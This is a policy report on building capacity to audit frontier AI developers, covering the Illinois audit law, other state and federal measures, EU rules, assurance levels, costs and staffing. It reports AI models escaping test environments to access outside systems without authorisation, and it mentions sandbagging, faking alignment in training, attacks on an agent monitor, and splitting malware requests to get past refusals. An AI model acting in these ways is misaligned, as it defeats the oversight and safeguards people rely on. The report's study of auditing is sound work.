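# Building the capacity and expertise to audit frontier AI systems

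## What a frontier AI audit is and who now requires one

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of what an AI developer claims about the safety and security of its most capable systems. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. The auditor gathers evidence, compares the developer's claims and practices with stated criteria, and reaches a reasoned conclusion that regulators, customers and the public can rely on.

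Frontier AI audits are modelled on financial audits. A listed company prepares its own accounts and an outside firm checks them, because investors cannot inspect the books and have good reason not to take the company's word. Similarly, AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, choose which results to publish, and keep much of the evidence secret, sometimes for sound security reasons. In the United States, outside scrutiny of that work was almost entirely voluntary until 2026. In July of that year, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, summarises the law for clients of the law firm Skadden. In September, six large companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

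### Evaluations, red-teaming and certification

People use several neighbouring words as if they meant "audit", and the differences matter once a law depends on them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure how often a model solves laboratory problems in virology, or test whether it can break into a simulated company network. An auditor may use the result, repeat the test or decide that the result is weak evidence. Even an excellent evaluation doesn't answer most of an auditor's questions, such as whether the developer protects the model from theft or whether anyone acted on the test results before release.

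In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model or its safeguards to try to make them fail. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but an unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence of safety, because the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. It is often based on an audit, but a certificate is either granted or not, whereas an audit report can include reservations and explain them. For example, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, the accountants' established examination of a firm's security controls, with AIUC's certificate and quarterly technical retesting.

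Desai runs an assurance firm that sells such services, so she benefits if the market grows, but her point about skills seems right. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Neither background automatically equips someone to do a whole audit.

### How much the auditor can see

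What an auditor can conclude depends on access, which people usually sort into three levels.

An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. This is enough to show that a model will do something dangerous, but it is a poor basis for concluding that it cannot, because a model that refuses may still have an ability that a better prompt would bring out.

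Grey-box access adds some of the internals. The developer might show the auditor the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or let the auditor train the model further through an interface without handing over the model. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. An auditor with the weights can retrain the model and study its internal activity as it runs.

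Testers want more access mainly for elicitation, the work of using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. A finding that a model lacks some ability is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. The main reason to limit access is security, because anyone who steals the weights has the model, including any dangerous abilities, and can usually remove its safeguards.

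These levels describe access to a model. An audit also needs access to the company, including its documents, its logs and the staff who made the decisions. Anthropic described its October 2026 opening to outside evaluators in these terms, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. How much access an audit needs depends on how confident its conclusion must be, and one proposal grades audits by that confidence on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

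### One audit, from claim to report

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework in which it promises to test, before each release, whether the new model can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. If the model can, the developer promises to hold it back until safeguards block that help. The developer then releases a model and reports that the safeguards are good enough.

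The auditor first turns the commitment into questions it can answer: which test the developer used, what score counts as expert-level help, whether the developer tested the version it released or an earlier one, and who had the authority to overrule the result. The auditor and developer also agree on the scope of the audit, and readers of the report need to know what it excluded. Desai warns that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

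The auditor then reads the test records, reruns a sample of the tests, and assesses whether the developer's elicitation was as strong as a determined attacker's would be. Red-teamers attack the safeguards. Interviewers talk to the people who approved the release and compare their accounts with dated messages and minutes. For example, the records might show that engineers trained the model for another three weeks after the testing team finished its work on an earlier version. The developer would then have broken its commitment, even if the released model turned out to be harmless. An auditor could discover this only from the records, not by prompting the model.

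The auditor then has to judge how much the deviation matters. If three weeks of extra training could not plausibly have changed the result, the auditor may report substantial compliance with one deviation. If the training involved biology data, the auditor probably cannot report that. This is the step that needs expertise in frontier models, and a checklist does not help much.

Under the Illinois act, the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

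In this example, the auditor checked whether the developer had kept a promise it wrote itself, and a vaguer promise would have been easier to keep. The Illinois act also lets each developer choose the capability thresholds that trigger action, though it specifies the topics that a framework must address.

### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

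According to Levi and colleagues, a company needs an auditor if it has developed a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's transparency law uses the same two thresholds, and New York's adds a minimum of $100 million in computing costs.

The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An auditor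 working to this act therefore has no mandate to examine other harms, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

The auditor must also check that the developer complies with several duties besides the framework. A developer must publish a transparency report, which includes the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable public authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The auditor must also assess the internal controls the developer uses to stay in compliance.

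The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first crosses the thresholds if that is later. The first Illinois audits may therefore cover frameworks that have been legally in force for only a few months, although developers that already publish a framework for California will have that to build on.

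The act sets two requirements for auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and they must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Both requirements are weaker than they sound. In financial auditing, the first phrase refers to a body of rules that the accounting profession spent decades writing, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent yet. The act also leaves open how an auditor demonstrates competence, and to whom. Frontier AI auditors can show a list of past projects, but not a licence like an accountant's. In practice the developer will make the first judgement when it chooses whom to hire, and the attorney general, who has sole power to enforce the act, could presumably challenge the choice afterwards.

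Violations of the act, including failure to have the audit done, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies covered, with revenue of $500 million, these maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest they are trivial. The act gives private parties no right to sue. Publication of the report is probably a stronger incentive than the penalties, provided the redactions don't remove most of its substance.

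### California and Virginia

California's existing frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety information but not to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the state's choices in implementing the law as important for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

In 2026 California's legislature added two measures about the auditors themselves, both described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will establish standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", these bills' term for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting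 an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified on the California bills and commented on the Illinois one, so its account is sympathetic to the bills.

On this description, California has regulated the supply of audits but left it to others to require them. SB 813 starts a process for writing standards, and registration under AB 1405 controls who may enter the market. Neither shows that a particular auditor can do the work, though a registry could later require proof of this. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so a firm that wants to audit them for Illinois's purposes will probably also have to deal with California's registry.

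Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body, to study how the state might license independent auditors through a new or existing agency, and to recommend legislation. If the process works as its supporters intend, legislators will have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027. For now, the law doesn't place any duty on developers or set qualifications for auditors.

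### The White House accord

At the federal level, the audit commitment is a promise made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

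- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any tendency to get into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
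- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of the above and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents had prompted the worry about models getting into other people's systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. The best known was OpenAI's, whose victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

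The structure is familiar from banking and sensible, but the accord lacks detail and force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Duball also described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president opposes and on which Congress had reached an impasse by the end of September. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai objects more specifically that the accord does not define who is qualified to make an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

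It had no dates either, until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. SpaceX now appears in the list in place of xAI. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. That loose wording could cause trouble, because an auditor who monitors a model from day to day becomes one of the controls, and somebody else then has to check whether that control works. The table of deadlines in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, assigns the monitoring to the internal team alone, which fits the September text better. Stan also notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any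 work.

Anthropic had already appointed its first evaluators by then. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and reported early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise and independence, neither of which the accord defines. The expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can mislead (a model may, for example, fake good behaviour while in training). To be independent, evaluators cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

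These criteria are reasonable, and no other text discussed so far offers as much on independence. But Anthropic wrote them, chose the evaluators and controls the access, and no law stops it from changing its mind. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight, which is hard to know before METR publishes. It is also unclear whether an "evaluator" under the September accord satisfies a December pledge to hire an "auditor". The pledge's drafters may not have intended a distinction.

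### The European Union

The EU's approach to outside scrutiny is different, and it deals more fully with what happens when no suitable evaluator is available. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they pose. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so.

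Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own testing. To count as adequately qualified under the Code, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets where necessary. This definition is more specific than the Illinois wording, but it concerns evaluators who test models and barely addresses auditors of the company itself.

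A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator may still release its model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must justify the absence of an outside evaluator in its report to the EU's AI Office.

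The provision's drafters plainly expected a shortage of evaluators. The provision also weakens the incentive to end that shortage, since a developer with few evaluators to choose from can proceed on its own judgement. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. For a large company, that is a far larger potential fine than Illinois's, but it applies to breaches of the Act, not of the Code's rule on evaluators.

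### Duties ahead of auditors

These dates are in an awkward order. The six signatories of the accord are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 but don't have to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who signs a contract in December will not yet know what the client's controls are supposed to achieve. California's working groups still have standards to write, and Virginia has yet to decide whether to license anyone. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028 whether or not either state has finished.

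Waiting for a mature profession before requiring any audits would slow the profession's growth, because few people train for a job that nobody has to hire for, and a legal deadline gives firms a reason to invest. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an auditor who is competent by the standards of 2026 may not be by 2028.

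Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one, so that they can find problems while failing has no consequences. The year 2027 is a good time for this. Prospective auditors have at least as much to gain, since very few of them have ever audited a frontier developer from beginning to end.

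## Deciding how deep to audit and how much capacity that takes

A developer that wants a trial audit in 2027 first has to decide how deep the audit should go. Testing one model for three weeks takes a small team and a few hundred thousand dollars. Overseeing a whole company continuously would cost millions of dollars a year, and nobody yet knows how to do all of it. That choice also determines how many auditors the field needs.

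*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for grading audits by depth. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the think tank plans pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor. But several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from a bigger market.

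### How a sound test can mislead about a company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because risk comes from how its models, computing hardware and management interact. An auditor can test one part correctly and still mislead readers about the company's risks. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. A developer runs many systems, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Anthropic's 2026 incidents, for example, started in test environments, so even a flawless audit of only the public Claude app could have missed the problem.

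Configuration drift occurs when a developer changes a model's standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, but not the model itself. These changes can be made in minutes, and they affect how the model behaves. For example, an auditor might find in March that a chatbot's filter blocks nearly all requests for help with malware. If the developer loosens the filter in April because legitimate security researchers have complained, the March finding is out of date.

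A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might refuse to write a piece of malware but agree to write each of its harmless-looking components in a separate chat. A program that divides up the task and joins the pieces then gets the malware anyway. Testing a part alone can also overstate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk when it is surrounded by strong controls.

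The last kind is a mismatch between security boundaries. For example, a developer may protect its public service with strict logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while hundreds of engineers can copy the model's weights from an internal server. A thief who takes the weights bypasses all the public defences. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

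### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion, including a conclusion that a company's safeguards are poor. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust, examines more of the company and rules out more of the errors above. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant for finding mistakes and negligence. An auditor who wants a good chance of catching deliberate deception needs AAL-3 or AAL-4.

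| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
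| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, including weights; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of sites at short notice | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do some red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. Brundage and colleagues call this level of access black-box, although it includes next-word probabilities, which many people would class as grey-box. A typical conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Auditors can detect abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between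 a company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal, undisclosed models and anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not count such a brief engagement as an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The team repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, attacks the safeguards at length and looks inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). It also checks statistically that the model under audit is the one customers use, which guards against some configuration drift. Interviewers compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say happened. The developer in the earlier example, which kept training its model for three weeks after the safety tests, would probably get past an AAL-1 auditor but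 not an AAL-2 one. AAL-2 can expose cherry-picked results and sloppy practice, but it can miss hidden systems and skilled fraud because it depends on the sampled areas being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. Auditors review major training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, while automated monitoring checks for changes in the models' behaviour. Records of computing use help auditors detect whether the developer has secretly carried out a large training run. Auditors should catch most concealment, but they still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Tampered chips or collusion among several parties could therefore defeat the audit.

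AAL-4 is for situations in which one side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, pay whistleblowers for reporting hidden computing, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Signed statements from the hardware would support their findings. The remaining weak points would be evasion techniques that no designer has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

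Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest "leading" might mean having produced, within the past year, a system less than three months behind the state of the art. Illinois's duties seem to call for AAL-2 in substance, whatever the company's size, because an auditor can't judge compliance or internal controls from one system's outputs and the company's written statements.

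### What auditors had piloted by December 2026

The AAL-1 date was safe because such audits already existed. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's own work among the first AAL-1 audits.

AAL-2 seems to have arrived later than forecast. The projects that most resemble it began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the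 conditions and limits of the team's work.

The pilot looks like AAL-2 in duration and access, and including internal use reduces the danger of portfolio blindness. But it covers only one kind of risk, under what Apollo Research calls "scoped rules of access". It was announced on 16 November, so the four months of work will last until at least mid-March 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Some less publicised audit may have met the AAL-2 standard earlier, but the public evidence suggests that work of this depth at the largest developers was only starting at the end of 2026.

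The forecast for AAL-2 also depended on better protection for secrets and on standard methods. A 2026 pilot that MINT Research describes made some progress on secrecy by hiding the evaluator's test prompts from Google, which stops a developer from preparing its model for them. Developers' own secrets also need protection, which is a separate problem. Good access alone does not raise an audit to AAL-2 either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes that point in its title, and the levels depend as much on what auditors do with their access as on how much they get.

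An AAL-3 engagement could conceivably begin in early 2027, perhaps as an extension of one of these projects, but showing that it worked would take years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology. They reported that tools for keeping both a model and its tests secret had worked only on small systems that no customer used. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's weights or infrastructure. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted the meeting, lists cryptographic proofs, confidential computing and physical sensors among the topics. These are mostly still being researched, so late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4.

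### What six audits a year would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. They call the figures loose and very uncertain, and don't break them down.

Suppose auditors examine six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, once a year. Six AAL-1 audits would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and six AAL-2 audits at least $6 million. If one auditor costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office costs and computing, the AAL-1 budget pays for 6 to 12 person-years of work and the AAL-2 budget for at least 20.

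The cost per auditor is a guess, and so is the price of an AAL-2 audit, since "$1 million or more" sets only a minimum. This table shows the results for different values of both.

| Cost of one auditor for a year | Person-years for six AAL-1 audits | For six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each | For six AAL-2 audits at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 9–18 | 30 | 90 |
| $300,000 | 6–12 | 20 | 60 |
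| $500,000 | 3.6–7.2 | 12 | 36 |

Apollo Research's pilot offers a rough check on the cost. It took six people four months to cover one kind of risk at one company, which is two person-years, or $600,000 at the assumed rate. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If each category needed as much work as Apollo's pilot, one audit would take eight person-years and cost $2.4 million, and six audits would take 48 person-years and cost $14.4 million. These figures may be too high, because some of Apollo's work is research that later auditors won't have to repeat, but $1 million still looks low for a thorough AAL-2 audit.

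Developers can afford any of these sums. Even six companies that only just met the Illinois act's revenue threshold would have combined revenue of $3 billion, and $14.4 million is less than half a per cent of that.

The harder problem is finding enough people at the right time. Illinois's common start date may make the audits bunch together. If auditors had to fit 20 person-years of work into four months, they would need 60 people at once, and 48 person-years would require 144. They would also need the right mix of specialists, because an expert in biological weapons can't fill in for someone who tests network security.

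Automation may reduce the work of auditing, and Brundage and colleagues expect some savings from it. But they also think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out those savings.

### Staffing estimates from other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) approaches the capacity question by examining how nine other industries arrange their audits. Eight are American: aircraft, medical devices, radio equipment, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each, the paper examines who develops the audit's rules and methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

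In a comparison of industries, public bodies did more of the audit work where possible harm is great, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and claims are expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Public bodies also do more in industries with few companies, where there are fewer audits to carry out.

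Stein and colleagues estimated staffing for AI audits by counting the public employees who work on audits in each industry, dividing by that industry's revenue, and scaling the result to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
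| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio equipment, credit ratings, company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

They conclude that if AI turns out to be as risky and concentrated as the industries near the top, a country like the United States will need hundreds of public auditors.

This arithmetic is fragile, as the researchers warn. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying about 40 people, in a market worth well under $1 billion, many times over. The figure for company accounts includes only two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. It therefore can't show that overseeing private auditors takes few people. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work involved. If the same six developers doubled their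 sales without releasing more models, this method would double the estimated number of auditors needed. The $25 billion figure dates from 2024 and is long out of date.

The paper's second estimate is more useful for planning. The researchers asked 11 practitioners from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much staff time each part of an audit would take. For high-risk models in the following one to three years, the answers ranged from 10 to 100 people for a month on red-teaming by weapons experts, and the same range for drawing out dangerous abilities and tendencies. Together, these two tasks would take 1.7 to 17 person-years per model. For six developers with one major model each, the total would be 10 to 100 person-years, excluding any review of security or governance. Most frontier developers release more than one model a year, though an auditor need not repeat every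 test for each.

The practitioners gave their estimates in early 2024, when hardly anyone had done this work, and the tenfold range shows how unsure they were. Still, their estimates and the calculation from Apollo Research's pilot both suggest that 20 person-years is too few for six AAL-2 audits. Anyone building capacity for these audits would do better to plan for 50 to 100 person-years.

### Public or private auditors

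Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, take part directly in the most sensitive tests, which concern critical risks such as threats to national security, need grey-box or white-box access and involve dangerous information. Private firms could audit governance and most security, and run simpler black-box tests, under public supervision.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for nearly everything, though they expect AAL-4 to need direct government involvement. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and can't adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also don't want to concentrate too much power over AI in governments, which already regulate it and use it for national security. In their plan, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work.

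The two proposals therefore agree about most governance and security audits. They disagree mainly about who should test a model's most dangerous abilities.

The evidence for public auditors is weaker than the nine cases suggest. Stein and colleagues describe who conducts audits in each industry but don't measure whether the audits work. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An agency can be formally in charge of an audit while the company does much of the checking.

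Governments can build capable audit teams, at least on a small scale, which weakens the case against public auditors. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access, and that government institutes were involved in the few experiments with deeper access. British and American government testers had also found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Private non-profits can get deep access too, as METR and Apollo Research recently have.

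The small number of developers also weakens the case for a private market. Private firms are good at expanding to meet demand, which matters when thousands of products need checking, but six developers produce only a modest number of audits. With so few clients, an auditor can easily become dependent on one of them, and dependence on a few large clients contributed to the failures at Enron and Wirecard. Private auditors are still faster and pay better, and a country whose government is a major user of AI has good reason to want some auditors outside the government.

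Government specialists should probably test for abilities related to weapons, because they may have classified knowledge that private firms lack, and private auditors should do most of the rest. Dividing the work could itself cause abstraction errors. If a government laboratory tests the model while one firm inspects security and another reviews governance, each may reach a sound conclusion without anyone noticing how the problems combine. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, with access to the security findings. The lead auditor would also need the government's results, so at least some of the team would need security clearances.

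Illinois relies on private auditors whom the developers choose. A public inspector of their work could start small. One method Brundage and colleagues suggest is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. By the estimates above, repeating one of six AAL-2 audits each year would take three to eight person-years.

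## Recruiting and training auditors

Six AAL-2 audits a year might take 50 to 100 person-years of work. The accounting profession could easily staff that much work, but very few people can audit a frontier developer today. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the Illinois act "describes a profession that does not exist". Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that supporters of outside auditing are worried too.

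Demand could also grow quickly. A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in November 2026, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Six developers with one major model each would need six audits and 18 evaluations a year.

### The skills an audit team needs

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) divides AI audits into five kinds: AI system, training design, deployment, security and governance audits. One person is unlikely to be expert in all five. The table lists the main skills and the tasks that need each one.

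| Skill | Audit tasks |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Rerun the developer's tests, retrain copies of the model, read training logs |
| Elicitation | Bring out hidden abilities; judge whether the developer tried hard enough to find them |
| Statistics | Choose which logs and tests to sample; work out how much of a result could be chance |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | Look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose or knows it is being tested |
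| Cybersecurity | Test the protection of the weights; attack safeguards; judge how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are |
| Biosecurity | Decide whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon |
| Hardware | Compare computing records with declared training runs; inspect data centres at the higher assurance levels |
| Organisational audit | Interview staff, trace decisions through records, test internal controls |
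| Law | Interpret the developer's duties, handle confidential material, check the wording of conclusions |

Many tasks need two of these skills at once. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Getting past the refusal requires skill in elicitation, but only someone who knows the biology can tell whether the resulting recipe would work.

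Auditing organizations need engineers who can run tests reliably and in bulk as much as they need researchers who can invent them. In a job advert, METR concedes that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed to play a formal part in regulation.

Some of the work also requires judgement that no single row of the table captures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team with deep access studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. An auditor who has never run a research project would struggle to weigh such evidence.

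### Does the team have to mirror the developer?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. He argues that nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks.

Experience training large models can help auditors check what developers tell them. If a developer trained its model for another three weeks after the safety tests, its engineers might describe the extra training as a minor fix. An auditor who has trained large models would know which records to ask for and whether that description was plausible, whereas a lawyer or an accountant would probably have to accept it.

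Taken literally, though, the rule demands too much. Checking work often takes less expertise than doing it, and one experienced engineer can check the work of several kinds of specialist. The expertise needed also depends on the audit's scope. An AAL-1 audit of one system does not need someone who can design a data centre. Small teams can also do good work on narrow questions. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They did not need a team that mirrored OpenAI's staff, though their six person-weeks of work would not have supported a conclusion about the whole company.

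The rule also leaves out skills a development team may lack. Few machine-learning engineers know how to interview a nervous manager or test whether someone wrote meeting minutes after the fact.

A more practical test is to name, for each conclusion in the draft report, the person on the team who would have noticed if the developer's explanation was wrong. If there is no such person, the lead auditor should bring in a specialist or drop the conclusion. At AAL-3, where auditors may examine any process or decision, this test comes close to Chiodo's rule.

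### How many people do this work now

The largest group works at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has over 100 technical staff. In a job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. The government started the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million.

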